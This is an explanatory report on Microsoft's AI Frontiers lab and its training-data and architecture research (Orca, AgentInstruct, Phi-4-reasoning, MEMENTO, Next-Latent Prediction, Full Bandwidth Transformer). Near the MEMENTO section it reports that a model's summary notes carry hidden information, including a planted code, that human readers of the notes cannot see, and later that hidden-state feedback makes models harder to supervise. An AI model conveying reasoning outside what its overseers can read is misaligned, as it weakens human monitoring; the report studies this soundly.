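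The Orca models learned from explanations of this kind. The first Orca paper, with Ahmed Awadallah as last author, appeared in June 2023, four months before AI Frontiers started. Orca 2 followed in November. GPT-4 demonstrated many ways of solving many kinds of task, and the small model learned how to approach those tasks. In the panel transcript that Microsoft Research published, Awadallah said his team was not trying to give the small model new knowledge.

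### AgentInstruct: from raw documents to exercises

This method still needed a set of questions to start from. *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) started from raw documents instead and had agents write both the exercises and the answers. One example begins with a web article explaining that too much uric acid forms crystals in the joints and kidneys.

In the first step, an agent rewrites the document in a form that suits the skill to be taught. For reading comprehension, the team built nine such agents, which produce texts such as debates, meeting transcripts and poems, and the program picks one at random. In this example, it picked an agent that writes arguments, which turned the article into a short passage saying that high uric acid may raise the risk of cardiovascular disease, although nobody has established that one causes the other.

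A second group of agents then writes tasks about the passage, using a list of 43 question types. One agent, in a question like those in law school admission tests, asked which of five statements most strengthens the argument that high uric acid increases the risk. The best choice was that many patients with cardiovascular disease have high uric acid. Some of the others were easy to dismiss, such as the claim that dietary supplements lower uric acid.

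Two agents handle the last step, refinement. A "suggester" proposed adding an option that seems to support the argument without addressing cause and effect. An "editor" then added one about a study that links high uric acid to hypertension and diabetes but shows no direct cause. It also replaced the supplements with a placebo-controlled trial in which lowering uric acid did not reduce disease. The student now has to notice that the trial weakens the argument and that the study only appears to support it.

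The team built such pipelines for 17 skills, including coding, creative writing and using software tools, and generated about 22 million exercises. They added 3.8 million older ones, mostly from the earlier Orca projects and public collections. They then created Orca-3 by training Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all 25.8 million exercises for about 200 hours on 152 Nvidia A100 chips. For comparison, they trained another model, Orca-2.5, on the older exercises alone. The scores below, in percent, are from 2024.

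| Benchmark | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (school and professional exams) | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 58.6 | 60.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 44.7 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 76.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |

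Mitra and colleagues reported that Orca-3 improved on GSM8K by 54 percent over Mistral's own chat version of the model. That is a relative increase, equal to 29 points, and Orca-2.5 had already gained 20 of those points without any of the new data. AgentInstruct deserves more credit for the gains on AGIEval and MMLU, where the older exercises had made little difference. Neither set of training data helped on GPQA, where all three small models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Orca-3 scored slightly below Mistral's version there, a difference of six questions out of 448.

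The method still required people to design the pipeline for each skill, and running so many agents was expensive. Errors and biases in the documents could also carry over into the exercises. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls controlling task complexity a recurring challenge in generating data to train agents.

### The Phi models and who made them

AgentInstruct and Orca changed what a model learns after pretraining, and the Phi models applied a similar idea to pretraining. At the 2024 panel, Sébastien Bubeck said the secret of the Phi models was in the title of the first Phi paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*. His team looked for text that, like textbooks and unlike most novels, packs a lot of reasoning into few words. He said this reduced the total computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of a thousand, but he did not say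 which models he was comparing. Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, focused on common sense. No textbooks exist for that subject, so the team had to find inventive ways to produce them.

By the time of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, most of the training data was synthetic. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) argue that such text is sometimes better for learning than human writing. A person may work out a math problem elsewhere and write the answer first, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before seeing the reasoning. Text generated word by word doesn't have this problem. The team also had a model answer each question several times, and dropped the question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or unclear if none did.

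Microsoft's notice credits AI Frontiers with the whole Phi family, which is too generous. The first Phi paper came out in June 2023, before the lab existed. Bubeck's team also developed Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, and although he helped lead the lab early on, his post was in the GenAI group. The Phi-3 paper has more than 100 authors, including Bubeck and Awadallah, and the model seems to have been a joint effort across the company. The Phi-4 paper lists 27 authors, including Bubeck but not Awadallah, and gives their affiliation as Microsoft Research.

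The lab's claim is strongest for Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025. Awadallah led the project, and the report thanks Kamar and Hosn for their support. Ten of its 23 authors had worked on Phi-4, and five of those ten handled the data and supervised training with Arindam Mitra, the first author of AgentInstruct, and one other colleague. The model therefore brought the two lines of research together, as Kamar had wanted in 2024. It is less clear whether the smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning came from the lab. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes it as a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe, and *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) thanks the "entire GenAI team" for help with review, deployment and turning it into a product. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model was developed outside the lab.

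### Phi-4-reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. To turn Phi-4 into one, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, 2025) looked for "teachable" prompts, which lie just beyond what the model can already do. For many questions they had no verified solution, so they treated a strong model's most common answer as correct and measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4, gave the same answer. They kept the questions with a clear gap between the two models. They also used other models to estimate how many steps each question required, so that they could favor questions that tested reasoning rather than recall.

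The researchers also had models rewrite some problems so that a program could check the answer, but their published example is flawed. In the original problem, points lie on two sides of a triangle ABC, certain perimeters are equal, and the task is to prove that the triangle is isosceles. In the rewritten version, AB = 13, BC = 10, and the task is to find AC. No such triangle exists, because the original conditions force AB and BC to be equal. One bad example is little evidence of how common such errors were, and the synthetic math problems as a whole improved results by 3 to 10 percent on competition problems from 2022 to 2024.

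The team then used OpenAI's o3-mini to generate reasoning and answers for more than 1.4 million prompts, and trained Phi-4 on the results. While tuning the data mixture, they found that they could work out the best proportions for math and for code separately, then put the two together without testing every combination.

A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, went through a short stage of reinforcement learning on math problems. For each problem the model wrote eight responses, and a program scored them. Correct answers earned between 0.5 and 1, with deductions for very long ones. Wrong answers earned between −1 and −0.5, and the shortest did worst, which pushed the model to think longer when it was failing. The training rule compares each response with the other seven:

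advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight responses are correct and receive a reward of 1 each, while the other six receive −0.5. The mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.65, so a correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is another reason to choose problems of the right difficulty. The team kept the version from step 90, which had been trained on about 6,000 problems, because training it further brought no more gains.

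The results were strong for a model of this size. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US Math Olympiad, Phi-4-reasoning scored 63.1 percent and the plus version 78.0. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, scored 70.4, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 51.5. R1 scored higher than the plus version in graduate-level science (73.0 to 69.3) and coding (65.9 to 53.1). Reinforcement learning on math did not improve coding, and it made responses about one and a half times as long.

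Abdin and colleagues acknowledged that such comparisons are uncertain. The exam has only 30 problems, and a model can answer the same problem differently each time. Even averages over five attempts could differ by 5 to 10 points, so the team averaged over 50 attempts. They also reported that the model worked best in English, could handle only about 32,000 tokens at once, and sometimes gave answers that contradicted its own reasoning. On an automated safety test, it did slightly worse than Phi-4.

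### The 2026 models: images and a shorter memory

Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, extended the approach to images. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, including John Langford, and acknowledges the AI Frontiers team and its leadership. Much of the work was cleaning up public data. Someone looked through each dataset for five to ten minutes and sorted out its faults. Where the questions were good but the answers wrong, GPT-4o and o4-mini wrote new answers. Some material came from the lab's work on Fara, its model for operating a computer. In a test on a smaller version, adding 400,000 examples of locating items on a screen raised the score for finding buttons and menus from 48 to 60 percent.

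The team trained the model on 200 billion tokens of images and text, compared with more than a trillion for several competitors. Using less data made the model less accurate. With the same limit on output length, the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat it on eight of ten tests.

A reasoning model stores a set of numbers for every token it writes so that it can refer back to that token later. Over thousands of tokens, this store, called the KV cache, fills the chip's memory. To limit this memory use, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, in *MEMENTO* (April 2026), trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks, summarize each block in a short note, and then delete the block from memory. Langford and Awadallah were co-authors.

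The training data came from another pipeline. The team split 228,000 existing reasoning texts into blocks. A language model scored every gap between sentences as a place to cut, and an ordinary algorithm chose the cuts. A model then summarized each block, and a second model graded the summary. In the first round, 28 percent of the summaries passed, and the others failed mostly because they left out a formula or a number. After two rounds of feedback, 92 percent passed. On average, a block of 1,150 tokens became a summary of 194. At the end of a tenth such block, a model would have 9 × 194 + 1,150 = 2,896 tokens of reasoning in memory, compared with 11,500 without the summaries.

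In practice, the peak fell by a factor of two to three on most models. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the peak on the 2026 AIME fell from 3.2 to 1.7 gigabytes, while accuracy dropped from 75.2 to 72.6 percent. The notes did not cause all of this loss, since a control model that the team retrained on the same texts without them also fell, to 74.1 percent. The 8-billion-parameter version lost more accuracy, but reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

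The team also found that the numbers the model stores for each note carry information from the full block that the note's text leaves out. The model computes these numbers while it can still see the block. When the researchers recomputed them from the text of the notes alone, accuracy on the 2024 exam fell from 66 to 51 percent. In another test, they hid a five-digit code in a block and could partly recover it from the numbers stored for later notes. Although the notes are easy to read, someone who supervises the model by reading them sees only part of the information it carries forward.

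### Imitation and tuning to the tests

Phi-4 scored 56.1 percent on GPQA and 80.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 50.6 and 74.6. These results are good evidence against the strong form of the argument that imitation passes on a teacher model's style but not real ability. Critics have long raised this doubt, and Mitra and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Arnav Gudibande and others that makes the argument.

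A student model can outperform its teacher because it can be trained on answers that are better than the teacher's typical ones. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and researchers ask it the same question 25 times and keep the majority answer. If the attempts were independent, that answer would be right about 85 percent of the time. Real attempts share errors, so the gain is smaller, but the selected answers can still be more accurate than the teacher's typical ones. Checking generated code by running it has the same effect.

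Phi-4 did poorly on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0 percent, lower than Phi-3 and far below GPT-4o's 39.4 percent. This fits Awadallah's description of the method as teaching behavior. Phi-4-reasoning also did worse than its teacher model, o3-mini, in most areas, including the 2025 AIME and coding.

The suspicion that the lab tuned its models to the tests is partly justified. Orca-3 scored 9.55 out of 10 on Orca-Bench, but the researchers drew that benchmark from the same pipeline as the training data, and GPT-4 set the standard for a perfect score. The team also chose the version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus that did best on the 2024 AIME, so its 81.3 percent on that exam probably overstates its ability somewhat.

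Exams written after a model's training data was collected are a fairer check. Phi-4 did well on American math competitions held in November 2024, after the team had finished collecting data, and the 2025 AIME came too late for the training data of Phi-4-reasoning. A year later, Kontonis and colleagues ran the unmodified Phi-4-reasoning on the 2026 exam and it scored 71.7 percent, so its ability in math was evidently real. But it looks less exceptional beside Qwen3-8B, which has little more than half the parameters. In the same table, Phi-4-reasoning averaged 55.1 percent over 11 math contests and Qwen3-8B averaged 54.3, while in coding Qwen3-8B led by nine points. The two models came out at about the same time, so by then the Phi recipe no longer gave a model a clear advantage for its size.

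Others took up the approach. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) credits the Phi series with showing that large synthetic datasets can train competitive small models. In its experiments, models with 1.7 billion parameters learned more from a carefully structured synthetic collection than from Cosmopedia, an open attempt to reproduce the Phi data. Because both collections are synthetic, the comparison is stronger evidence for careful design than for machine-written text in general.

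### Data work and the return to research

Langford associates work on training data with organizations that only scale, which would put much of the lab's best-known output on the scaling side. But that distinction is hard to maintain. Finding out which questions are teachable, or that the mixtures for math and code can be tuned separately, took experiments whose results nobody could have predicted from a scaling curve. Langford himself co-wrote the paper in which Aneja and colleagues call data quality "the primary lever for model performance".

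These projects are good evidence that a fairly small group can get much better results from a model of a given size. They are weaker evidence that research can replace scale, because the teacher models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which OpenAI had already paid to train. They also provide little evidence about the new training methods from New York.

Memento comes closest to testing whether a gain found in a small model survives in a larger one. On average across five groups of tests, it lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by 3.5 points in the 32-billion version. The smaller loss is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two model sizes, and the larger is still about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

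## New training objectives and architectures from the New York researchers

The New York researchers wanted to change the standard training method, which the lab's work on training data mostly left in place. Langford names three results: Dion3, an improved optimizer; Next-Latent Prediction, which he says "enables extrapolation"; and the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which he says makes models substantially more powerful through recursion. The last two aim to address weaknesses in how transformers learn from text and generate it.

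### Next-token prediction

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and passes it up through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position collect information from the positions before it. The top layer's output is the hidden state hₜ, from which the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

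L_next-token = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ)

With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.99 adds 0.01. Reducing the loss therefore makes the whole training text more probable under the model.

During training, the model always receives the real earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the computer can work on all positions of a text at once, without waiting for the model to write, but the real tokens can also give away part of the answer.

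### A puzzle that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, showed this with a small path-finding puzzle. Suppose node 7 is the center of a star with two arms, 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The model reads the connections in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path:

connections 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 1→8, 7→3, 5→1; start 7, goal 4; path 7, 3, 9, 4

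Only the step from 7 to 3 is difficult. Two connections leave node 7, and to choose between them the model has to trace the path back from 4 to 9 to 3, or look ahead along both arms. The later steps are easy because only one connection leaves each of nodes 3 and 9. With teacher forcing, the model always has the correct 3 in its input when it predicts 9, so it soon learns to look up the connection that starts at the current node. It then gets every later step right but guesses the difficult one, so its loss is 0.69 on that token and almost zero on the rest. When it generates a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. With d arms, it reaches the goal in 1/d of cases.

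Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. More training doesn't easily correct the shortcut, because once a model has learned it, only one token per example still produces a useful error. Hu, Ahn and colleagues proved in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that once a model has perfected the shortcut, finding the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing all the bits but one doesn't help in guessing the parity, so a model that has learned part of the rule does no better than one that has learned nothing, and the training error doesn't indicate how to improve. A transformer can represent the solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

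The obvious remedy is to make the model predict the whole path without showing it the correct earlier nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan solved some graphs this way, but Frydenlund (2024) notes in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that the method did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with an objective that does not require the model to predict text from left to right. A reasoning model could also write out the backward search before answering. The puzzle is good evidence of a flaw in plain next-token training, but several methods may overcome it.

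The New York group's earlier method was the Belief State Transformer, introduced in a paper with Langford as last author. It has two encoders, one that reads the beginning of a text forward and one that reads the end backward. The model is trained to use both to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. In the puzzle, it therefore also has to work backward from the goal, which the shortcut doesn't help with. It solved all three kinds of graph that Hu and colleagues tried, including one with two arms of 20 nodes. After training, it needed only the forward encoder. But training was slow, because a text of T tokens has on the order of T² pairs of beginnings and endings. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer. A later version, which used 2 percent of the pairs and a single set of parameters for both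 encoders, was still about four times slower. The models that wrote stories had only about 80 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues called their experiments a proof of concept.

### Next-Latent Prediction

Next-Latent Prediction aims at the same result for much less computation. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer together with a small second network, which takes the current hidden state and the next token and predicts the next hidden state:

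ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here f is a simple network of three layers. By feeding its own predictions back in, it can also look d steps ahead. The loss has three terms:

L = L_next-token + λ₁ L_latent + λ₂ L_KL

L_latent = (1/d) Σᵢ SmoothL1(hₜ₊ᵢ, ĥₜ₊ᵢ)

L_KL = (1/d) Σᵢ KL( p(· | hₜ₊ᵢ) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊ᵢ) )

L_latent measures how far the predicted hidden states are from those the transformer computes when it reaches these tokens. SmoothL1 grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. L_KL compares the token probabilities computed from the predicted and the real hidden states, and is zero when the probabilities match. The team gave all three terms the same weight in its largest experiment.

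A model could trivially lower L_latent by making all its hidden states alike. The next-token term discourages this, and the team also treated the real next hidden state as a fixed target, so training could not move it toward the prediction. The error still flows back through hₜ into the transformer, so the extra terms change the model itself. After training, developers can remove the small network and run the transformer as usual.

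The theory is about what hₜ has to contain. A belief state is a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does. Suppose a story names its heroine in the first line and then doesn't mention her for fifty tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the hidden states in between don't need to contain the name, because attention can retrieve it later. The small network gets only hₜ and one new token, so if later hidden states depend on the name, hₜ has to contain it.

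Teoh and colleagues prove that hₜ is a belief state if two assumptions hold exactly: the model gives the true probabilities of the next token, and the small network correctly predicts the next hidden state. The hidden state then yields the next token, the two together yield the next hidden state, and so on to the end of the text, so the proof only requires looking one step ahead. No real training run satisfies either assumption, and the theorem doesn't establish how close an imperfect model comes. Nor does it guarantee a short summary, since the complete text would also count as a belief state. The pressure to compress comes from the hidden state's fixed length.

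The main rival method, multi-token prediction, trains a model to predict several future tokens. Teoh and colleagues argue that it creates no theoretical pressure to form belief states. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyze its gradients and argue that it does push models toward belief states. Such a push would not guarantee that belief states form, but it would affect how much Next-Latent Prediction can add.

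### Where predicting the hidden state helped

The team tested Next-Latent Prediction on a harder version of the star puzzle than the one used for the Belief State Transformer. The harder version had a fixed set of 200,000 training examples and node numbers up to 100, while the other supplied new graphs throughout training and had node numbers up to 50. Next-Latent Prediction solved nearly all puzzles of every kind, including stars with seven arms of seven nodes, on which the Belief State Transformer began to fail.

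A second test used 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. All the models learned to predict legal turns perfectly. The researchers also checked whether the models had learned the street map. If two partial routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should continue both in the same way. The model with Next-Latent Prediction did so in 71 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary transformer and 64 percent for multi-token prediction. When the researchers replaced most of the models' chosen turns with random detours, the Next-Latent Prediction model still completed 95 percent of its routes validly, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary transformer.

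Multi-token prediction also reached 95 percent with detours. Its hidden states had an effective dimension of 57.7, making them almost as compact as those from Next-Latent Prediction, at 52.7, and much more compact than those from ordinary training, at 160.1. This fits Zhong and colleagues' argument better than the claim that multi-token prediction creates no such pressure.

The difference is clearer in Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model gets four numbers and has to reach a target in three equations. Given 14, 83, 88 and 91 and a target of 23, for example, it can write 83 − 14 = 69, 91 − 88 = 3 and 69 ÷ 3 = 23. Teoh and colleagues trained models on 500,000 problems and tested them on 10,000 with targets they had not seen. An ordinary transformer solved 33.1 percent and the Belief State Transformer 42.3 percent. The other methods' scores depended on how far ahead the models predicted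 in training. Joint multi-token prediction, an earlier method that Langford also worked on, shows the model the intervening tokens when it predicts later ones.

| Steps ahead (d) | Multi-token prediction | Joint multi-token prediction | Next-Latent Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 57.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |

The weaker models made most of their mistakes in the last equation, where they wrote false arithmetic to reach the target. Next-Latent Prediction did this less often. Its lead is large when the models predict one step ahead (d = 1) but nearly disappears at eight steps (d = 8), so its main advantage is that it needs little extra computation. A 1.3-billion-parameter model using it with d = 1 trained as fast as an ordinary one, while multi-token prediction with d = 8 cut the speed almost in half. The hidden-state term, L_latent,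 contributed more than L_KL, since the model solved 50.7 percent of problems without L_KL but only 38.2 percent without L_latent.

The benefit for ordinary language was much smaller. The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on eight sets of questions. The ordinary model averaged 58.8 percent. Next-Latent Prediction matched that with d = 1 and averaged 59.2 percent with d = 2. The new method was slightly worse at predicting the next token of the web text, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 10.8 or 10.9, compared with 10.5 for the ordinary model. Teoh and colleagues called the gains modest and inconsistent, and suggested that larger models might benefit more.

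Speed is a better reason to use the small network, which can draft several tokens with little computation. The full transformer then checks the whole draft at once and keeps the part consistent with its own predictions. With d = 2, this made generation 3.3 times as fast for books and 2.4 times as fast for code, compared with about 1.7 times for both using multi-token prediction with the same d. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried draft lengths from two to ten tokens for each kind of text and reported the fastest.

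Langford's claim about extrapolation rests mainly on another experiment. Each token stood for a way of rearranging five objects, and the model had to keep track of the resulting order. The team trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 tokens and tested them on 36. The transformers failed beyond the training length, with or without Next-Latent Prediction. The small network, which developers normally remove after training, did extrapolate. It had learned to update the hidden state one token at a time, and it was more than 95 percent accurate at 36 tokens with fewer than half as many parameters as the transformers.

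### What a transformer discards between tokens

That experiment came out of early discussions of the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which puts recursion into the main model. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain that the idea starts from how little an ordinary transformer passes from one token to the next. Their model has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. In an ordinary transformer of that size, the top layer produces a hidden state of 1,536 numbers at each step. The transformer uses this state to choose a token, then discards it and feeds only the token back in at the bottom. The choice of token carries at most log₂ 100,352 ≈ 16.6 bits.

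The layers keep some of their work in the KV cache, but a layer can read only what the layers below it produced for earlier tokens. For example, layer 3 can't use what layer 20 computed one token ago. If the model reaches an intermediate result in its upper layers and needs to process it further, starting from the lower layers, it has to output the result as text or compute it again.

The Full Bandwidth Transformer feeds the top layer's hidden state back in together with the new token:

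uₜ = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

Here eₜ is the embedding of the token the model has just written, and uₜ is what enters the bottom layer in its place. W_H and W_G are tables of learned numbers, σ turns every number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. For example, if an entry of the transformed hidden state is 2.0 and the token's gate is 0.25, 0.5 enters the bottom layer. The team chose this form because it feared that a model could learn to ignore a hidden state simply added to the token. In a smaller trial, the team saw no sign of that, and simple addition worked about as well.

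To check that the information arrives, the researchers gave the model short pieces of code that set a variable to 0 or 1 and then did up to 256 irrelevant operations. Each piece ended with a colon, and a simple classifier tried to read the variable from the numbers entering the bottom layer at that point. Without feedback it did hardly better than chance, and with one step of feedback it was right every time. Wang and colleagues point out that this shows the value is available there but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

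Feedback adds two matrix multiplications per token during text generation, and on one H100 chip it reduced the speed only slightly, from 214 to 209 tokens per second. It doesn't lengthen the chain of computation, because an ordinary transformer already works through all its layers for each token in turn. The feedback lets more information pass from one token to the next.

### Training with feedback without waiting for every token

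Feedback makes a transformer harder to train. An ordinary transformer can process a training text of 8,192 tokens all at once. With feedback, the input at each position depends on the top layer's output at the previous position, so a direct method would have to process the text one token at a time, as older recurrent networks did, and would leave most of the chip's capacity unused.

Wang and colleagues instead run the transformer over the whole text several times. The first pass is ordinary. The next pass uses the hidden states from the first, shifted one position to the right, and each further pass uses those of the pass before:

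pass 1: hₜ⁽¹⁾ comes from eₜ

pass k: hₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ comes from (W_H hₜ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

Every state a pass needs exists before the pass begins, so the model can process all positions at the same time. The training loss is the next-token loss of the first pass plus the average loss of the later passes. Including the first pass preserves the model's ability to work without feedback, as it normally does while reading a prompt. For the same reason, the team left the feedback out of a stretch of random length at the start of each text in the later passes.

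Each extra pass costs about as much as the first. On eight Nvidia B200 chips, a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. The researchers therefore used ordinary training for the first 75 percent of a run and added feedback only at the end. In their cheaper schedule, 22 percent of the training used two passes and 3 percent used three, for an average of

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes

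A run on 200 billion tokens then takes as much computation as ordinary training on 256 billion. The schedule that needed more computation used three passes throughout the last quarter of training, for an average of 1.5 passes over the full run.

With k passes, the training covers feedback across only k − 1 tokens, but the model later generates hundreds, and nothing ensures that the feedback stays stable for that long. When the researchers trained with only one and two passes, the feedback became unstable once they ran more passes than they had used in training. The small share of three-pass training fixed this at 200 billion training tokens, and the loss stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. At 400 billion, the same schedule became unstable again, and the researchers had to use more passes. They could not explain why three were usually enough. A company would have to find a suitable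 schedule by experiment, which is expensive with a very large model.

### Results with one billion parameters

The team trained models with about 1 billion parameters on the data mixture Microsoft had developed for Phi-4. It trained two versions of the Full Bandwidth Transformer on 400 billion tokens, one with the schedule that required less computation and one with the schedule that required more. The table below shows the percentage of problems the models solved after a short further stage of training to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. For the Full Bandwidth Transformer, the table gives the better score from reading the prompt either once without feedback or a second time with it, and the 400-billion-token column shows the version whose schedule required more computation.

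| Test | Standard, 200B tokens | Full Bandwidth, 200B | Standard, 400B | Full Bandwidth, 400B | Standard, 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 38.6 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that their models match or approach standard ones trained on about 50 percent more tokens. The table includes no standard model trained on exactly 50 percent more, but the claim seems conservative on these tests. The 200-billion-token model was about level with a standard model trained on twice as many tokens, and its pretraining took 36 percent less computation (equivalent to ordinary training on 256 billion tokens, against 400 billion). The 400-billion-token model took as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens and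 beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests.

Some of these leads are small, such as the one on MATH-500, which is eight problems out of 500. The trillion-token model also processed four times as many tokens per training step as the others, which may have affected how much it learned from each token. But the feedback clearly helps. With it switched off, the same 400-billion-token model scored 68.1 on GSM8K and 45.4 on MATH-500, slightly below the standard model trained on the same amount of text. The extra training passes alone therefore can't explain the gain in mathematics.

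The design did not improve results on every test. Before the instruction stage, feedback brought no consistent gain on MATH-500, especially in the models trained on more text. The trillion-token model still scored higher on HumanEval. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the Full Bandwidth Transformer scored 34.8 percent at best, compared with 34.9 for the standard 400-billion-token model and 36.6 for the trillion-token one. Scores on a writing test hardly differed.

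The researchers had expected feedback to shorten the model's reasoning, because the model could carry intermediate results in its hidden state without writing them down. Feedback did shorten the reasoning of models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500 as a decimal, one such model wrote out a long division without feedback but gave 0.274 directly with it. The effect was much weaker after the instruction stage, or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which come from ordinary step-by-step writing, taught the model to write out every step again, but they did not test this.

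### An outside test and the question of size

In November 2026 Xiong, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Yale, who had no stake in the lab, confirmed that the Full Bandwidth Transformer's feedback also helps a different kind of model. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) tested it on mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters but use only a small part of them for each token. The feedback lowered the loss in all three sizes tested, including by 0.013 in both the 1.6-billion-parameter and 4.0-billion-parameter models. It also raised the 4.0-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1 to 46.3 percent.

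But the gain was smaller than in the original experiments. An ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters needed 1.18 times as much text to reach the same loss, while the feedback made training take about 1.25 times as much compute. If enough text is available, training the ordinary model for longer would have taken slightly less compute. The group used only two passes in the last quarter, without the three-pass training that Wang and colleagues had found necessary for stability, so it did not test the design at its best.

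It also found that in two of its models, feedback from a layer block somewhat below the top worked better than feedback from the top layer, perhaps because the top layer specializes in choosing the next token. Xiong and colleagues' own design lets every layer read from several deeper ones, and an ordinary model needed 1.38 times as much text to match it. Other groups, including ByteDance with its Recycler, had been developing similar kinds of feedback. The New York group's general idea therefore looks stronger than its particular version. Wang and colleagues had left open which form would work best at large scale, "since we do not have the resources for verification".

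The biggest gap in the evidence is at that scale. Apart from the mixture-of-experts models, the largest model in the original tests of either method had 1.3 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts models had more in total, but the largest used only 162 million per token. Wang and colleagues believe that larger models could benefit more from feedback, because their top layers hold richer information. But larger models could also benefit less, since more layers give a model more room to recompute what it has discarded. The steady gain across Xiong and colleagues' three sizes is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

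Next-Latent Prediction still has open problems. Its hidden-state loss rose near the end of the largest training run, and the team could not find out why. How that loss changed during training also depended heavily on the optimizer. Teoh and colleagues expect that larger models will need a more powerful second network than the simple one in their experiments. They also didn't compare their method with newer forms of multi-token prediction, such as the one in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

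Neither paper tests its method in the long stage of reinforcement learning that turns a current model into a strong reasoner. This stage is harder than usual for the Full Bandwidth Transformer because developers often train on answers generated by a somewhat different version of the model, and the new version has to rebuild its own hidden states token by token to score them. Wang and colleagues suggest using a few parallel passes as an approximation and found that the estimated probabilities settled after about three, but they did not train a model this way. The design also doesn't yet work with methods that generate several tokens at once, so a company could not simply combine it with Next-Latent Prediction's fast drafting.

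Wang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback also makes a model harder to supervise. They proposed tools that read the hidden states directly but did not build any. Given Suleyman's views on human control, the supervision problem could have made Microsoft AI hesitate, but Langford doesn't mention it, and there is no public sign that anyone at Microsoft AI raised it.

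## Dion: a cheaper way to train large models across many chips

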